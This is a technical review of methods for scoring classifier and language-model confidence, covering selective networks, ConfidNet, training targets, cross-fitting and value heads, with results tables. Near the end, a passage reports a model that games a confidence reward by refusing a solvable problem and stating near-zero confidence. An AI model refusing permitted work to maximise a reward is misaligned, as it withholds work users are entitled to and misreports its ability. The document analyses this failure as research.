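*Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (Salem, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) is one of two attempts to repair SelectiveNet's selection head rather than discard it. During training, SelectiveNet weights images instead of selecting them, so an image with a selection value of 0.3 counts as three tenths of an image. The deployed system, however, must either answer or abstain. The Gumbel-Softmax version therefore accepts that image at random 30% of the time during training and counts it fully when it does, using a smooth approximation of the random choice to calculate gradients.

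On ImageNet-100, this raised accuracy at 80% coverage from 92.59% to 93.33%, and made no clear difference at 60% coverage or below. The gain of 0.74 percentage points is about half of what SelectiveNet gained from switching to the softmax response in the 2023 experiment. Salem and colleagues didn't test the softmax response, so their results don't show whether the improved selection head would beat it.

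Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, blame the signal that the selection head learns from. The selective loss teaches it to reject images with a high training loss, but a large network eventually has a low loss on nearly all its training images. Their remedy adds a term to SelectiveNet's objective that pulls the selection value towards the softmax response s of the prediction head:

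μ(g − s^γ)².

The weight μ sets the strength of the pull toward the target. The target is the softmax response raised to the power γ, so a response of 0.8 gives a target of 0.89 if γ is 0.5, and 0.57 if γ is 2.5.

The diagnosis is plausible but doesn't fully explain why the remedy should work. When the network classifies a training image correctly, its softmax response is the true class probability, e^(−ℓ). The softmax response therefore ranks these images exactly as the loss does, and it becomes just as uninformative when the network memorises them. The added term may instead help by giving the selection head a graded target, whereas the selective loss only pushes the head's output for each image up or down.

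The term also changes the classifier, because the gradients that Mishra and colleagues derive pass through the target too. When the selection value is above its target, the term makes the classifier more confident, even about an image that is hard for it to classify. Mishra and colleagues consider this a useful form of calibration. Applying a stop-gradient to s, so that the term affects only the selection head, would show whether it helps.

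They tested SelectiveNet and SYNC with both scores. The table gives error rates.

| Dataset | Coverage | SelectiveNet, selection head | SelectiveNet, softmax response | SYNC, selection head | SYNC, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 22.06% | 22.06% | 21.51% | 21.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 14.41% | 12.25% | 13.06% | 11.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 10.38% | 4.18% | 3.96% | 3.52% |
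| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 9.75% | 1.15% | 1.10% | 1.00% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100% | 21.07% | 21.07% | 20.19% | 20.19% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80% | 11.42% | 11.25% | 10.61% | 11.41% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 5.51% | 4.51% | 3.25% | 5.60% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20% | 4.37% | 0.93% | 1.27% | 2.33% |

SYNC clearly improves the selection head, lowering its error on CIFAR-100 at 50% coverage from 10.38% to 3.96%. The softmax response still does better there, although the SYNC results for the two scores on CIFAR-100 come from different networks, with γ = 0.5 for the selection head and γ = 2.5 for the softmax response. The results depend heavily on γ. With γ = 2.5, the selection head's error at 80% coverage was 15.91%, worse than in the original SelectiveNet. With γ = 1 for both scores, the selection head and the softmax response had nearly equal errors at 80% coverage (11.98% and 11.74%), but at 60% coverage the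 selection head's error was higher (8.90% versus 5.95%).

The best evidence for a jointly trained head comes from ImageNet-100. With γ = 1 for both, SYNC's selection head had a lower error than its softmax response at every coverage from 20% to 90%. Part of this gap is due to SYNC's weaker softmax response, which had an error of 5.60% at 50% coverage, compared with 4.51% for the original SelectiveNet's. But SYNC's selection head had a lower error than either, at 3.25%. At 20% coverage and below, the original SelectiveNet's softmax response had the lowest error.

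On the dataset of 196 car models, all four combinations differed by no more than about one percentage point at 80% coverage, so the gain on ImageNet-100 may not be typical. The ImageNet-100 networks were also much less accurate than those in the 2023 experiment, where SelectiveNet had a full-coverage error of 13.77% on a dataset also called ImageNet-100.

Mishra and colleagues report the ordinary classifier's error only at full coverage. They do not compare SYNC with the softmax response of a separately trained ordinary network at each coverage level, the comparison that matters most to a designer choosing between SYNC and no second head.

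## Training a confidence head on a finished classifier

SelectiveNet and the hint objective both change the classifier while training the confidence output, so it is hard to tell whether a lower error rate comes from better predictions or a better confidence score. A designer can instead train the classifier first, freeze it, and train a confidence head to score its predictions. The predictions no longer change, so any fall in selective risk must come from a better confidence ranking. The main remaining choices are what number the head should learn to output for each image and which images it should learn from.

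### Targets for the same prediction

The correctness label is the obvious target, but it is 0 for both a near miss and a confident error. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed a graded target, the true class probability, and also tested its ratio to the largest class probability. Another option is the classification loss, which is −log of the true class probability. The table gives all four targets for some three-class predictions.

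| Class probabilities | True class | Correctness label | True class probability | Ratio to the top | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | first | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.11 |
| (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | first | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.92 |
| (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | second | 0 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | second | 0 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 2.66 |

If the true class probability is above 1/2, the prediction is right, because the probabilities of the other classes sum to less than 1/2. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction is wrong, because the K probabilities average 1/K and so some other class must have a higher one.

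When the true class probability is between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes, the prediction can be right or wrong. With three classes, for example, the prediction is right if the probabilities are (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the first class is true, but wrong if they are (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and the second class is true. The true class probability is 0.40 in both cases. With a thousand classes, the range runs from 0.001 to 0.5. Corbière and colleagues found that very few CIFAR-10 predictions fell in the range where right and wrong predictions overlap, and suggested that this is because modern networks are overconfident.

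The ratio has no such overlap, since it is exactly 1 for every right answer and below 1 for every error. But it can be very close to 1 when the classifier narrowly picks the wrong class. The head also has to output the same value for every right answer, which may be harder to learn.

These guarantees apply to the target, which can be computed only when the true label is known. Anyone who knows the label can already tell exactly which predictions are right. The quality of a target therefore depends on how well a head trained on it performs without the label.

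### What an ideal head would output

A head trained with squared loss learns the average target over all inputs that look the same to it. Suppose that the classifier's probabilities are accurate and that it outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for some group of images. The true class probability is then 0.7 for 70% of them, 0.2 for 20% and 0.1 for 10%. Its average is the sum of the squared probabilities:

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

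The classifier is right on 70% of these images, so 0.54 isn't the probability of a correct answer. The guarantees also don't apply to the head's output, since 0.54 is above 1/2 and 30% of the answers are wrong. A head trained on correctness labels would output 0.70, and one trained on the ratio would output 0.54/0.7, or 0.77. A head trained on the loss would output 0.80, the entropy of the three probabilities.

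A sum of squares can also put predictions in the wrong order. It is 0.52 for (0.60, 0.40, 0) and 0.46 for (0.62, 0.19, 0.19), although the second prediction is right slightly more often. This can't happen with two classes, because the sum of squares always rises with the larger probability.

The difference between the two targets, the true class probability and the correctness label, shrinks when the classifier is overconfident. If it outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for images whose true classes occur in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average true class probability is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.69, while the average correctness label is 0.7.

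With unlimited data, the correctness label is a better target than the true class probability for ranking answers, and it is the only one of the four targets that gives a probability of being right. The true class probability could be better only with limited data, where the head might learn more per image from a graded number than from a 0 or a 1.

### ConfidNet's two stages of training

Corbière and colleagues first train a classifier in the ordinary way and freeze all its parameters. They then train a confidence network, ConfidNet, with squared loss to predict the probability that the frozen classifier gives the true class of each training image. ConfidNet takes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and passes them through five fully connected layers, ending with a sigmoid.

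The second stage trains the head together with a separate copy of the backbone, so the features can adapt to estimating confidence. It uses a lower learning rate and no dropout to keep the copy close to the original. Fine-tuning the copy with dropout on brought no improvement.

The follow-up thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022), gives the training settings. The first stage lasts 100 passes through the data with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and the second lasts very few passes at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. After each stage, Corbière keeps the version that best detects errors on validation images. The number of layers in the head matters little. On images of house numbers, three layers were already enough to beat the softmax response.

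### How much ConfidNet improved error detection

The main measure in these experiments is AUPR-Error, the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are treated as the positive class. The evaluator flags predictions one at a time, starting with the least confident. Recall is the share of all errors flagged so far, and precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors. Suppose there are five predictions, and only the first and third to be flagged are errors. Precision is then 1 at the first error and 2/3 at the second. A common way to compute the area is to average these precisions, which gives 0.83.

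On a large test set, random confidence scores have an AUPR-Error close to the classifier's error rate. A classifier that makes more errors therefore tends to have a higher AUPR-Error, so the measure is suitable only for comparing confidence scores for the same predictions.

On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet reached an AUPR-Error of 49.94%, compared with 45.36% for the softmax response. AUROC rose much less, from 91.53% to 92.12%. At the cutoff that accepted 95% of the right answers, ConfidNet still accepted 44.9% of the errors, compared with 47.5% for the softmax response.

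Corbière later repeated the experiments with five training runs per dataset, and the averages show how much each stage contributed. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. All values are AUPR-Error in percent.

| Dataset and network | Softmax response | Head on frozen backbone | Head with fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.25 | 58.42 | 59.72 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 36.08 | 44.54 | 45.45 |
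| SVHN, small convolutional | 46.20 | 48.49 | 48.64 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 | 50.18 | 53.72 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 | 71.30 | 73.55 |

Corbière's claim that the head improves significantly on the baselines before fine-tuning holds for the digits but not for CIFAR-100, where the head's average was identical to that of the softmax response and the whole gain came from fine-tuning the copied backbone. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning contributed about two thirds of the gain. A designer who attaches a small head to a large frozen classifier, without fine-tuning a copy of the backbone, should therefore expect a smaller gain than the headline results.

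Because the copy adds computation, Corbière also compared ConfidNet with an average of two classifiers. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet had an AUPR-Error of 54.00%, against 48.81% for the pair. But averaging two networks usually removes some errors, which lowers AUPR-Error even if the ranking is equally good. The AUROCs were much closer, at 92.39% for ConfidNet and 92.26% for the pair. Neither measure gives the pair a higher score for avoiding errors.

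On CIFAR-100, averaging a hundred runs of the classifier with dropout switched on gave an AURC of 0.101, compared with 0.108 for ConfidNet and 0.113 for the softmax response.

ConfidNet's output also needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error was 22.4% for the softmax response, 15.6% for ConfidNet and 5.2% for the softmax response after temperature scaling.

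### Correctness labels against graded targets

Corbière compared several targets and losses on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The losses included focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to examples the head predicts poorly, and a ranking loss, which penalises the head for scoring a wrong answer above a right one.

| Training target | AUPR-Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| True class probability | 49.94% | 92.12% |
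| Ratio to the top probability | 48.78% | 92.06% |
| Correctness label, cross-entropy | 47.95% | 91.94% |
| Correctness label, focal loss | 47.76% | 91.93% |
| Right answers ranked above wrong ones | 44.04% | 91.49% |
| No head (softmax response) | 45.36% | 91.53% |

The true class probability was the best training target, but it beat correctness labels by only 0.18 percentage points of AUROC. The losses also differed, with squared loss for the true class probability and cross-entropy for the labels. Training on the labels with squared loss would show how much of the AUROC gain comes from the target.

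Corbière argues that the graded target gives the head more information about each prediction, which matters most when errors are rare. Results on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel, only partly support this explanation. Errors are common there, and the ratio did best, at 51.35%, but correctness labels (48.96%) still did worse than the true class probability (50.51%).

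*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by ConfidNet's co-author Thome, returns to labels. It estimates confidence for models that match images with text, using a head trained with a weighted cross-entropy to separate right answers from wrong ones. This target doesn't depend on the loss that trained the original model, and a designer can use it with only the model's image and text features, without access to the model itself.

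### Predicting the loss or its rank

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, trained a head to predict the classification loss. They used it to choose which unlabelled images to pay people to label, picking those with the highest predicted loss. The head, called the loss prediction module, reads features from four depths of a ResNet-18, reduces each set to 128 numbers and combines them into one output.

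This module trains together with the classifier, so it faces the moving target problem: the losses shrink as the classifier improves, and a head trained with squared error mostly learns to follow their general level. Yoo and Kweon tried this and got a poor predictor. They therefore compare images in pairs. If image i has a higher real loss than image j, and the head predicts losses a and b for them, the penalty is

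max(0, 1 − (a − b)).

Predictions of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, are in the right order but differ by only 0.2, so the penalty is 0.8. The penalty is zero once they differ by at least 1. It doesn't depend on the general level of the losses. Yoo and Kweon also stop the module's gradients from reaching the classifier after 120 of the 200 passes through the data.

On CIFAR-10, the module eventually ranked 90.7% of image pairs correctly by loss. This figure includes pairs in which both answers are right, so it isn't comparable with AUROC for detecting errors. The practical benefit was small. The final classifier was right on 91.0% of images when Yoo and Kweon used the module to choose training images, and on 90.6% when they used the entropy of the class probabilities. The module had a clearer advantage in locating people's joints in photographs, where the network doesn't produce class probabilities.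 Its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the real loss, compared with 0.45 for an improvised entropy score.

When the classifier is frozen, its losses no longer shrink, so the main argument for pairwise training disappears. Ranking images by loss gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by true class probability, since the loss is −log of that probability, but squared error emphasises different differences depending on which one the head predicts. True class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 are almost the same, but the losses are 4.6 and 6.9. Much of the training of a head that predicts the loss therefore goes into distinguishing bad errors from worse ones, which doesn't help a system that should reject both.

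### The shortage of errors

Whatever the head's training target, the classifier's own training images give it few mistakes to learn from. The problem is severe on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (2021) reports that heads trained there with cross-entropy, focal loss or ConfidNet's loss accepted nearly 100% of the right answers but caught almost none of the errors. These rates depend on the cutoff for accepting an answer, so the scores might still have tended to rank right answers above wrong ones.

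Holding images out of the classifier's training gives the head a more representative sample of the classifier's mistakes, but leaves the classifier with fewer images to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tested this trade-off by training ConfidNet on either the classifier's training images or a validation set of 10%. The values are again AUPR-Error in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and network | Softmax response | Head trained on training images | Head trained on held-out images |
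|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.25 | 59.72 | 38.22 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 36.08 | 45.45 | 31.90 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 46.20 | 48.64 | 43.15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 | 53.72 | 53.01 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 | 73.55 | 73.82 |

For the three digit classifiers, the head trained on held-out images performed worse than the softmax response, which needs no head. These classifiers are so accurate that a small held-out set contains few errors. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two choices differed by less than the variation between runs.

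The error counts help explain the tie on CIFAR-100. The classifier was right on 95.6% of its 45,000 training images and 66.0% of the 5,000 held-out images, so it made roughly 2,000 training errors and 1,700 held-out errors. The head therefore had about the same number of mistakes to learn from in either set. A larger network that fitted its training images perfectly would favor held-out data, because it would leave no training errors to learn from.

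Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, argue for held-out errors on principle. Their method trains a second model to predict the first model's loss, and they warn that errors on training data make it underestimate uncertainty on new data. (They then subtract an estimate of the noise in the data, to find where more examples would help. A system that decides whether to answer should skip this step, because a hopelessly blurred digit is a good reason to abstain.)

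### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting gets a held-out error estimate for every image without permanently taking any away from the classifier. With five folds, it works as follows:

1. Split the training images into five equal parts.
2. Train five classifiers, each on four of the parts.
3. Run each classifier on the part it didn't see, and record the target for every image.
4. Train the final classifier on all the images, and train the head on the recorded targets.

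*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why cross-fitting works for prediction errors in general. Each model is tested only on examples it wasn't trained on, so the recorded errors have approximately the same distribution as the final model's errors on new data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 9% error rate, a held-out tenth of the 50,000 images would supply about 450 mistakes. Cross-fitting would supply about 4,500, or slightly more because each classifier trains on only 80% of the images.

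The main drawback is having to train five extra classifiers. The head's input is also a problem, because separately trained networks arrange their features differently. The seventeenth feature might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another, and a head can't learn from a mixture of the two. Taking the features from the final classifier doesn't solve this, because that classifier was trained on these images and its features for them may look more certain than its features for new images.

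One solution is to give the confidence head only inputs that mean the same in every network, such as sorted class probabilities. Another is to use a pretrained backbone that is never trained on these images, and refit only the prediction head for each fold. The features are then the same in every fold, and the five extra classifiers take very little compute to train.

Lahlou and colleagues use a similar procedure to collect errors before their main experiments. They repeatedly split the data at random, train on all parts but one, and record the losses on the part left out. Their error predictor has to learn from many versions of a model, and they found that the raw input alone wasn't enough, so they added features such as how common similar examples were in the training data and how much the model's predictions varied.

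Related examples, such as all of a hospital's scans of one patient, also have to go into the same fold. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) uses five folds to test corrections to confidence scores, but cautions that items from the same source end up on both sides of every split, so it also tests the corrections on a whole set left out of the fitting.

### A target with a margin between right and wrong

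In August 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCPα*, proposed a target that keeps right and wrong answers apart while still grading the errors. The target is 1 for every right answer. For an error, it is

p_y / (p_max + p_y + α),

where p_y is the true class probability, p_max is the largest class probability and α is a constant of at least 0. For (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) with the second class true and α = 1/3, this gives 0.40/1.183, or 0.34. The simple ratio gives 0.89 for the same error.

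The target for a misclassified example is always below 1/(2(1 + α)), however many classes there are. In such an example, p_y is less than p_max, and the two sum to at most 1, so p_y is below 0.5. The bound on the target is 0.5 for α = 0 and 0.375 for α = 1/3.

The correctness label has the widest possible margin, from 0 to 1, so the margin alone can't be the reason to choose this target. As α grows, every error's target falls towards 0 and the target turns into the correctness label. Any advantage over labels must come from giving different errors different targets. The new target comes closer than the true class probability to measuring the chance of being right. For accurate class probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and α = 1/3, an ideal head would output 0.74, when the chance of being right is 0.7.

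Singh and colleagues tested this method on a frozen classifier that identifies ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, from 30-second clips. The classifier distinguishes 12 ragas and makes about one error for every eight right answers. To correct this imbalance, they included 20 misclassified clips in each training batch of 64, repeating clips as needed, and gave more weight to ragas with few errors. The table compares plain training with this balanced training.

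| Target | AUPR-Error, plain | AUROC, plain | AUPR-Error, balanced | AUROC, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class probability | 25.4% | 85.1% | 83.1% | 97.4% |
| Ratio to the top probability | 32.6% | 81.7% | 76.0% | 92.7% |
| Margin-controlled, α = 1/12 | 74.3% | 91.3% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

The softmax response had an AUPR-Error of 50.6% and an AUROC of 83.6%, so with plain training, a head that learned the true class probability was much worse than the softmax response at the main task of finding errors. Balancing the batches made the head far better. With the margin-controlled target and balanced batches, rejecting the 8% of clips with the lowest confidence raised the classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each raga, from 0.89 to about 0.98.

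Correctness labels did badly, with an AUROC of 76.8%, but Singh and colleagues tested them as an alternative to balanced batches rather than in combination with them. Their second task, checking a network that labels vocal ornaments in short frames of singing, allows a fairer comparison because the network makes one error for every 2.2 right answers, the same ratio as in the balanced batches. On that task, correctness labels had an AUROC of 92.9%, compared with 92.3% for the true class probability and 95.8% for the margin-controlled target.

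The results for different values of α also call for caution. AUROC was 97.4% at α = 0, 99.5% at 1/12, 96.9% at 1/6 and 98.0% at 1. Singh and colleagues say that every positive value beat zero, but several had a lower AUROC. A smooth change in the target shouldn't make the results rise and fall like this, so part of the peak at 1/12 may be luck. They also report the same scores they used to compare settings as the final result, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is.

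Balanced batches also change the scale of the output. If a head learns from correctness labels in batches with 2.2 right answers per error, but the real ratio is 8.1, its scores will be too low. Multiplying the odds by 8.1/2.2, or about 3.7, corrects them, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.79. The correction matters only when the scores are read as probabilities.

The largest doubt is about how the clips were divided, because Singh and colleagues don't say whether clips from one recording could appear in both the head's training data and its test data. If they could, the head might have learned which recordings the classifier gets wrong. *Learning to Discover* (2026), which uses the same music collection, counts 5,702 clips in the 12 ragas. The full collection has 501 recordings that average about 23 minutes, so a single recording can yield more than 40 clips.

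A test on a second music collection, with different recording conditions, is consistent with this worry. The head's AUROC fell to 62.6%, while the softmax response still reached 80.6%. Fine-tuning the head on 5% of the new clips raised its AUROC to 98.2%, which Singh and colleagues take as evidence that a few labels are enough to adapt it. But that 5% could include a clip from most of the recordings, so the test needs to be repeated with whole recordings held out.

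## Adding a confidence head to a language model

A language model's prediction head has one class for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The model writes an answer one token at a time, and the head gives probabilities only for the next token, so the network doesn't output the probability that the whole answer is right. A confidence head can estimate this probability, but the designer has to decide which token and layer the head reads, and how to grade a written answer.

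### Scoring and grading a string of tokens

The simplest confidence score combines the token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product, 0.36, is the probability that the model generates exactly that string. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is 0.71 here.

A language model might answer a question with "Paris" 50% of the time, "the city of Paris" 30% of the time and "Lyon" 20% of the time. The string "Paris" then has a probability of 0.5, although 80% of the answers name that city, and neither number is the probability that the answer is right.

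The score also depends on which tokens go into the average. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a model fill in a form with a short answer and an explanatory sentence. The geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.80 when they computed it over the short answer alone, and 0.64 when they computed it over everything the model wrote.

A confidence head takes features as input, and a language model has a separate list of features for every token at every layer. In most language models, a token's features can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Only the last token's features can depend on the whole question and answer, so designers often attach the head to that token's features at the final layer.

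Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input to a confidence head, using five language models and seven datasets. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the last token's features and an average over tokens were both consistently competitive. Adding the features of every layer didn't always help. On two multiple-choice datasets, asking the language model for a one-sentence explanation generally made the head worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, without making the language model less accurate.

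Correctness is harder to label for a text answer than for an image, because a right answer can be worded in many ways. Alves and Vermeersch counted an answer as right if it contained a reference answer or shared enough words with one. Their test questions often had several reference answers, and 81% of the model's answers passed. When only one reference per question was used, the measured accuracy fell to 74%.

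Srey and colleagues trained heads on labels from three automatic graders. One measured word overlap, one was a smaller model that checks factual consistency, and one was a large language model acting as a judge. The judge's labels consistently led to the highest AUROC. (The judge was also their default grader, which may have favoured heads trained on its labels.)

### Scoring the question or the finished answer

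A head that reads the last token of the question estimates whether the model can answer it. A head that reads the last token of the answer estimates whether that answer is right. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia as Canberra 70% of the time and as Sydney 30% of the time. The ideal question score is 0.7 whichever answer follows, while the ideal answer score is 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. In general,

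question score = Σ P(answer) × P(answer is right),

where the sum runs over all the answers the model might write. The question score can't identify the occasions when the model writes "Sydney". Its advantage is that it is available before the model spends any computation on an answer, so a system can pass a difficult question to a person or a larger model straight away.

Confidence heads on language models go back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied both kinds of score. They scored finished answers without an added head, by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and reading the probability of "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt also contained five answers the model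 had sampled for the same question.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" added a "value head" to a language model to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The head outputs a single logit, separate from the next-token logits. The model first wrote 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled 1 and 10 labeled 0, so the loss was lowest at a score of 2/3. The loss applied only at the question's last token, but training changed the whole model as well as the head.

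The table gives AUROC for a 52-billion-parameter model. The second version was trained on the first four tasks, and neither version was trained on the school maths problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

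The head trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well but was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model could complete a passage. It gave low scores to nearly all the passages. Larger models generally transferred better, and training on more tasks helped on every task in the table.

The sampled target can also be high when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give Owain Evans's example of asking a model to name a composite number (one with factors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that didn't know what "composite" meant could pick numbers at random and be right about three quarters of the time, so its target would be about 0.75.

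### A very small head on a frozen model

Alves and Vermeersch froze a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and trained one linear layer on its 2,304 final-layer features to score answers. This is about the simplest possible scoring head, with 2,305 parameters (one weight per feature and a constant). Fitting it took less than two minutes once the features had been stored.

Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and funded the study. All the results come from this one small model, and 98.5% of the 10,705 test answers come from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages that contain the answers.

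The table compares the confidence head with other scores for this model. The last column gives the share of answers that could be accepted using each score while keeping 95% of the accepted answers right.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error after rescaling | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 62.1% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 15.4% |
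| Random forest that reads only the text | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 22.7% |
| The same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Number the model writes with its answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0% |

The head ranks answers best, and its lead is largest when the system must be highly accurate. But before rescaling, its calibration error is twice that of the token probabilities. The low errors in the last two rows are less impressive because most of those scores are close to the overall accuracy. Across the test answers, the judge's score took only 13 different values and the written score took only 8.

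The head's loss function explains part of its poor calibration. About 75% of the training answers were right, and Alves and Vermeersch multiplied the loss on right answers by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, to balance the two classes. If a group of answers is right with probability q, the weighted loss is lowest at a score of

(q/3) / (q/3 + 1 − q).

This turns a true probability of 0.75 into 0.50 and one of 0.81 into 0.59. If every test answer had an 81% chance of being right, the calibration error would be 0.22, the reported value.

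The match is partly a coincidence, though, because the head's confidence varies between answers. At one cutoff, it accepts 62% of the answers, and 95% of those are right. Of the answers it rejects, 57% are right. The weighting would turn these probabilities into 0.86 and 0.31, a change of about 0.15 when averaged over all the answers. Splitting the answers into smaller groups could only reduce this average, so the weighting accounts for at most about two thirds of the calibration error.

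Stricter training labels probably explain much of the rest. Each training question had only one reference answer, so the head learned from labels that marked more answers as wrong. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against a single reference as well, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.07 to 0.03.

Multiplying the odds by 3 undoes the weighting and turns 0.59 back into 0.81, but it doesn't correct for the stricter labels. Platt scaling can correct for both. It multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one constant and adds another, with the constants fitted to a set of labelled answers. This reduced the head's calibration error to 0.006 without changing its ranking. The same scaling made every score in the table well calibrated, so the token probabilities' initial advantage in calibration is a poor reason to prefer them.

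The study provides little evidence about questions without a supporting passage. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions, the head had an AUROC of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.70) and the judge 0.66 (0.58 to 0.73). With only 164 test answers, these intervals were too wide to show which was better.

The head had an average AUROC of 0.82 on six question-answering datasets that it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.73 for token probabilities, and it had the highest AUROC on each dataset. But coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 21%, even with a cutoff chosen on the new answers, partly because the model answered only 65% of these questions correctly. All six datasets supplied a passage, and the prompt and grader were the same as for SQuAD, so the results measure transfer to new subject matter more than to new kinds of task.

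### Confidence written as text

A language model can write its confidence as a number in its output. This requires no access to the model's features, so it works even when the model is available only through an online service. Without special training, these numbers are often poor estimates. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to write a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the value head.

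Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Their models write a confidence between 0 and 1 and then an answer. For each maths question, the training code samples a group of responses and calculates the share p̂ with right answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A written confidence s earns

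−(s − p̂)².

If six of the eight answers in a group are right, p̂ is 0.75. A stated confidence of 0.75 then gets a reward of 0, the maximum, while 0.9 gets −0.0225. The confidence reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence, and the answer reward affects only the answer. Each group gives a new p̂, so the target changes as the model's ability improves.

They also tried training the model for accuracy first and then for the confidence reward alone. The confidence reward rose, but the responses became much shorter. Given a solvable vector problem, the model output a confidence of 0.003, followed by a statement that it needed more context.

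This works because the formula gives the maximum confidence reward whenever s equals p̂, however low p̂ is. If a model refuses every question, p̂ is always 0, so it can write 0 each time without working out which questions it could have solved. An unblocked target path in an image classifier creates a similar incentive to make the true class probability easy to predict. Li and colleagues' joint training discourages refusals because a refusal earns no answer reward.

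A single combined reward can work too. RLCR, another method they tested, writes the confidence after the answer and rewards the whole response with

r − (s − r)²,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a probability p of being right does best by writing s = p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so refusing a solvable question always costs something.

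The failure can occur only if the confidence reward changes parameters that also produce the answers. With a separate head on a frozen model, confidence training can follow accuracy training without this risk, because training the head can't make the model refuse.

Li and colleagues compared their method with a two-layer head on a frozen model trained only for accuracy. Both methods scored the question before the model answered it, and both were trained only on maths problems. The results are averages over several test sets for each kind of task.

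| Model size and task | AUROC, frozen model with head | AUROC, written confidence | Accuracy, frozen model with head | Accuracy, written confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, maths | 0.62 | 0.82 | 39.4% | 36.9% |
| 1.5 billion, code | 0.64 | 0.72 | 57.2% | 46.7% |
| 1.5 billion, factual | 0.57 | 0.71 | 19.8% | 18.9% |
| 3 billion, maths | 0.84 | 0.88 | 46.5% | 44.9% |
| 3 billion, code | 0.59 | 0.67 | 69.0% | 67.4% |
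| 3 billion, factual | 0.64 | 0.73 | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| 7 billion, maths | 0.84 | 0.71 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 7 billion, code | 0.62 | 0.72 | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| 7 billion, factual | 0.64 | 0.69 | 31.4% | 28.9% |

Written confidence had the higher AUROC in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was maths with the largest model, and that result depends heavily on a competition test of 30 problems. The model with written confidence solved one of them, so its AUROC of 0.40 on that test depends on the confidence it gave to a single right answer. Without that test, written confidence would be slightly ahead on maths too.

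But the model with written confidence was less accurate in eight of the nine comparisons, by more than ten percentage points in the worst case. A designer would have to weigh the lower accuracy against the better ranking. The comparison also leaves out heads that take the finished answer as input, which have more information than either method in the table.

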